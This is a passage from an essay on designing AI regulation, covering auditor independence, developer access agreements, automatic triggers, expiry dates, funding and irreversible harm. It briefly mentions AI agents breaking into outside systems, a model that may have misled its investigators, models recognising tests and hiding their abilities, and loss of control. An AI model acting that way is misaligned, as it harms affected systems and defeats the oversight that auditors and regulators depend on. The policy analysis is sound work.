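Lawmakers could require developers to keep their models safe without naming particular tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with such broad principles, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than broad principles and give developers more certainty about what to do, but they quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

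Broad wording is also easier to reinterpret. The Federal Reserve loosened Glass–Steagall by reinterpreting the words "engaged principally", and a later AI regulator could decide that "safe" means no worse than competitors' models. Schuett and colleagues' approach therefore needs a regulator with enough expert staff to challenge developers, and those staff are hard to keep through budget cuts.

### What auditors need from developers

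An AI auditor can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", which give it free access to their models. It also needs developers' permission to see unreleased models and internal records. According to CalMatters, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they can keep working with them.

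METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

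Replacing the free credits would be fairly cheap. An evaluator that ran one such inquiry a month would need just under $5 million a year, which a government or a large foundation could provide. Access is harder to replace, because the developer decides whether to give it unless the law requires it. METR was already asking for formal arrangements when its work consisted of informal pilots, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

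The terms developers offered in the autumn of 2026 varied widely. Anthropic gave six METR researchers office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

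OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but says they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can still publish unfavourable findings and explain how redactions affect them.

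Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas either AI company could give METR less access next year. Even a legal right of access might not be enough if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this.

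Some auditors also have commercial conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

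An earlier version of California's SB 813, the 2026 law on independent verification organizations, could have created a stronger conflict of interest. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that version would have shielded developers from some injury lawsuits if a designated private body had certified their models. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies.

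Legal protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but they would have had most reason to choose the easiest certifier to satisfy. Fathom's ambition doesn't prove that it would have been lenient. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, so the industry did not simply write it for itself. A group representing consumers' lawyers also opposed it.

### Automatic triggers and expiry dates

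In the licence example, the regulator weighs costs and risks each time, so a developer can dispute its judgment. Lawmakers could instead require a specific response when a particular event occurs, as Congress did for banks with prompt corrective action. For instance, if a developer's agents broke into an outside system, the developer might have to disconnect them from the internet until an auditor had identified the cause.

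Mehta proposes a more elaborate system that tightens controls as measured risk rises. One measure multiplies a model's effective training computation by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can affect. For a model with 10²⁶ operations and scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the result would be 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer persuaded the regulator to lower the first score to 0.4, the result would fall by half even though the model had not changed.

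International bank rules limit a similar problem by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. The same floor would keep the AI developer's figure at or above 2.9 × 10²⁵. Mehta also proposes publishing both figures so that outsiders could see the gap. But he concedes that AI has nothing like a bank's balance sheet to check, and that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance.

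An incident such as a break-in is harder to dispute than a score. But a trigger based on incidents works only after something has gone wrong, and it gives developers a reason not to look for incidents or report them. A trigger that fires too often would also strengthen demands to loosen the rules.

Mehta proposes relaxing controls when AI progress slows, which he thinks would help the system survive changes of government. This is safer than relaxing them after a period without accidents, because the controls themselves may have prevented accidents. The regulator would still have to be sure that progress had really slowed and that models were not hiding their abilities.

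Officials will sometimes have to grant relief that no trigger allows. An expiry date forces them to reconsider it, but they may keep renewing it, as Congress did when it extended its relief for thrifts five times. AI relief might also have to be much shorter. If a developer releases a major model every four months, a one-year waiver covers three, and customers may depend on all three by the time it expires. Tying the waiver to a single model would limit that dependence. The law could also require a new public finding before each renewal, though a regulator under pressure might just reuse the last one.

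Mehta would also put an expiry date on the regime itself, because a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or punish those it disliked. This is a real danger, and Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon makes it easier to imagine. But with an expiry date, the industry could end its duties just by blocking a renewal bill, as it could with Romano's sunset clauses. Courts and strict limits on how officials may use the data would be better protection against such abuse.

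### Paying and choosing auditors

A compulsory fee on developers could pay for auditors and their computing power without letting any developer choose who gets the money. Fees did not fully protect the American audit board, because the SEC controls the board's budget and cut it. An AI fee could also fall when auditors were needed most. If developers paid 0.1% of revenue and their revenue dropped from $200 billion to $100 billion in a crash, the auditors' income would fall from $200 million to $100 million. A reserve built up in good years would help, but lawmakers could spend it on something else.

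The state could also assign auditors to developers, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment and California's proposals of November 2026. This would ease the "soft pressure" Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer need a developer's goodwill to get the next job.

Few organisations can audit frontier AI developers. Suppose the state has six qualified auditors and four of them do other business with a developer. The state could assign only the other two to that developer, and if it found one of them too lenient, it might hesitate to revoke that auditor's licence because only one would remain. A developer could also hinder an unwelcome auditor by answering its questions slowly.

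One of Mehta's other measures could discourage this. It gives an hour of testing less weight when the tester is less independent or sees less of the model. In his illustration, which uses guessed weights, an hour with full access counts as one hour, and an hour with only the public version of a model counts as 0.2. Under such a rule, a developer that gave an independent auditor 1,000 hours with the public version would get credit for only 200, and would face stricter controls until it allowed more access.

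### Several regulators and regular reviews

A developer that wins relief from one authority may still have to answer to another. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI developers and the EU was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to The Next Web, the Commission can use its investigative powers if the panel warns that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The panel can therefore raise a problem that officials would rather ignore, though the Commission still decides what to do about it.

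Having several regulators helps less if they all use the same information. If two regulators each miss 40% of serious problems independently, only 16% will get past both. If both rely on one evaluator's report, they may still miss 40%. Each may assume the other is checking. Duplicate rules also strengthen the case for federal preemption of state rules.

Regular reviews could keep the rules up to date. Mehta suggests reviewing reporting requirements at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new dangers. An annual review would probably attract little public attention, so developers might supply most of the evidence and gradually get the rules they want. Existing duties should therefore continue if a review is late or reaches no decision. Reviewers should also have to consider whether any duty is too weak.

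### The danger of protecting a bad rule

All these protections would preserve a bad rule as well as a good one. Suppose the law requires every developer to run a test that models have learned to recognise. Automatic penalties, secure funding and several enforcers would keep developers running it, which might leave them less time for better tests. According to Stigler's theory, a rule that only large developers could afford to follow would be even harder to remove.

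Lawmakers could make the main duties and auditors' right of access hard to change, and let the regulator update thresholds and tests on its own. This seems the best compromise, but the regulator could still exempt more developers by changing its definitions, as the SEC did when it exempted more companies from the internal-control audit. Lawmakers could also require the regulator to run the old and new tests on the same models and publish both results before replacing a test. If the new test caught fewer dangerous models, outsiders would know before it replaced the old one.

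### Speed, rivalry and harm that nobody can undo

AI changes much faster than most industries with strict rules. Mehta notes that AI's cycles of progress last weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. Congress took eight years to raise the Dodd–Frank threshold that mid-sized banks had outgrown. An AI threshold might need changing within a year or two, so outdated rules and legitimate demands for relief should appear sooner than they did in banking.

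Developers can also cite rivalry between countries when they argue for relief. In the licence example, suppose a foreign company would soon release a similar model with the same flaw, so that half the expected harm would happen anyway. Suspension would then prevent only $1.5 billion of expected harm, less than its $2 billion cost. But a foreign release would not reduce the benefit of stopping a developer's own agents from breaking into its neighbours' systems.

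*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the idea that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained by deregulation would be short-lived. The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, since a country with a 2% lead could lose it during a brief suspension. He also argues that good rules help innovation, citing a pilot programme in which 67% of participants said a voluntary risk framework had streamlined their work. This is weak evidence about licences, which can stop a release. His argument that unsafe models would also endanger the country that built them is more convincing.

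The most serious difference is that some AI harms might leave no chance to tighten the rules afterwards. Regulators wrongly let insolvent thrifts stay open, but Congress could still close them later at great expense. A central bank can also lend money during a bank panic to stop the damage from spreading. Mehta points out that there would be no equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system had spread.

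The $300 billion in the licence example is the loss from a disaster from which society recovers. If the flaw could cause permanent loss of control over AI, the regulator should count a far larger loss, and even a tiny probability could justify suspension. But this reasoning has no obvious limit. If any conceivable chance of an irreversible disaster were enough to justify suspension, the regulator could never approve anything and would soon lose public support.

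A more workable approach would be to make relief depend on whether officials can reverse it. Giving a developer three more months to file a report does little lasting damage if it is a mistake, but if the regulator lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, it can never recall the copies.
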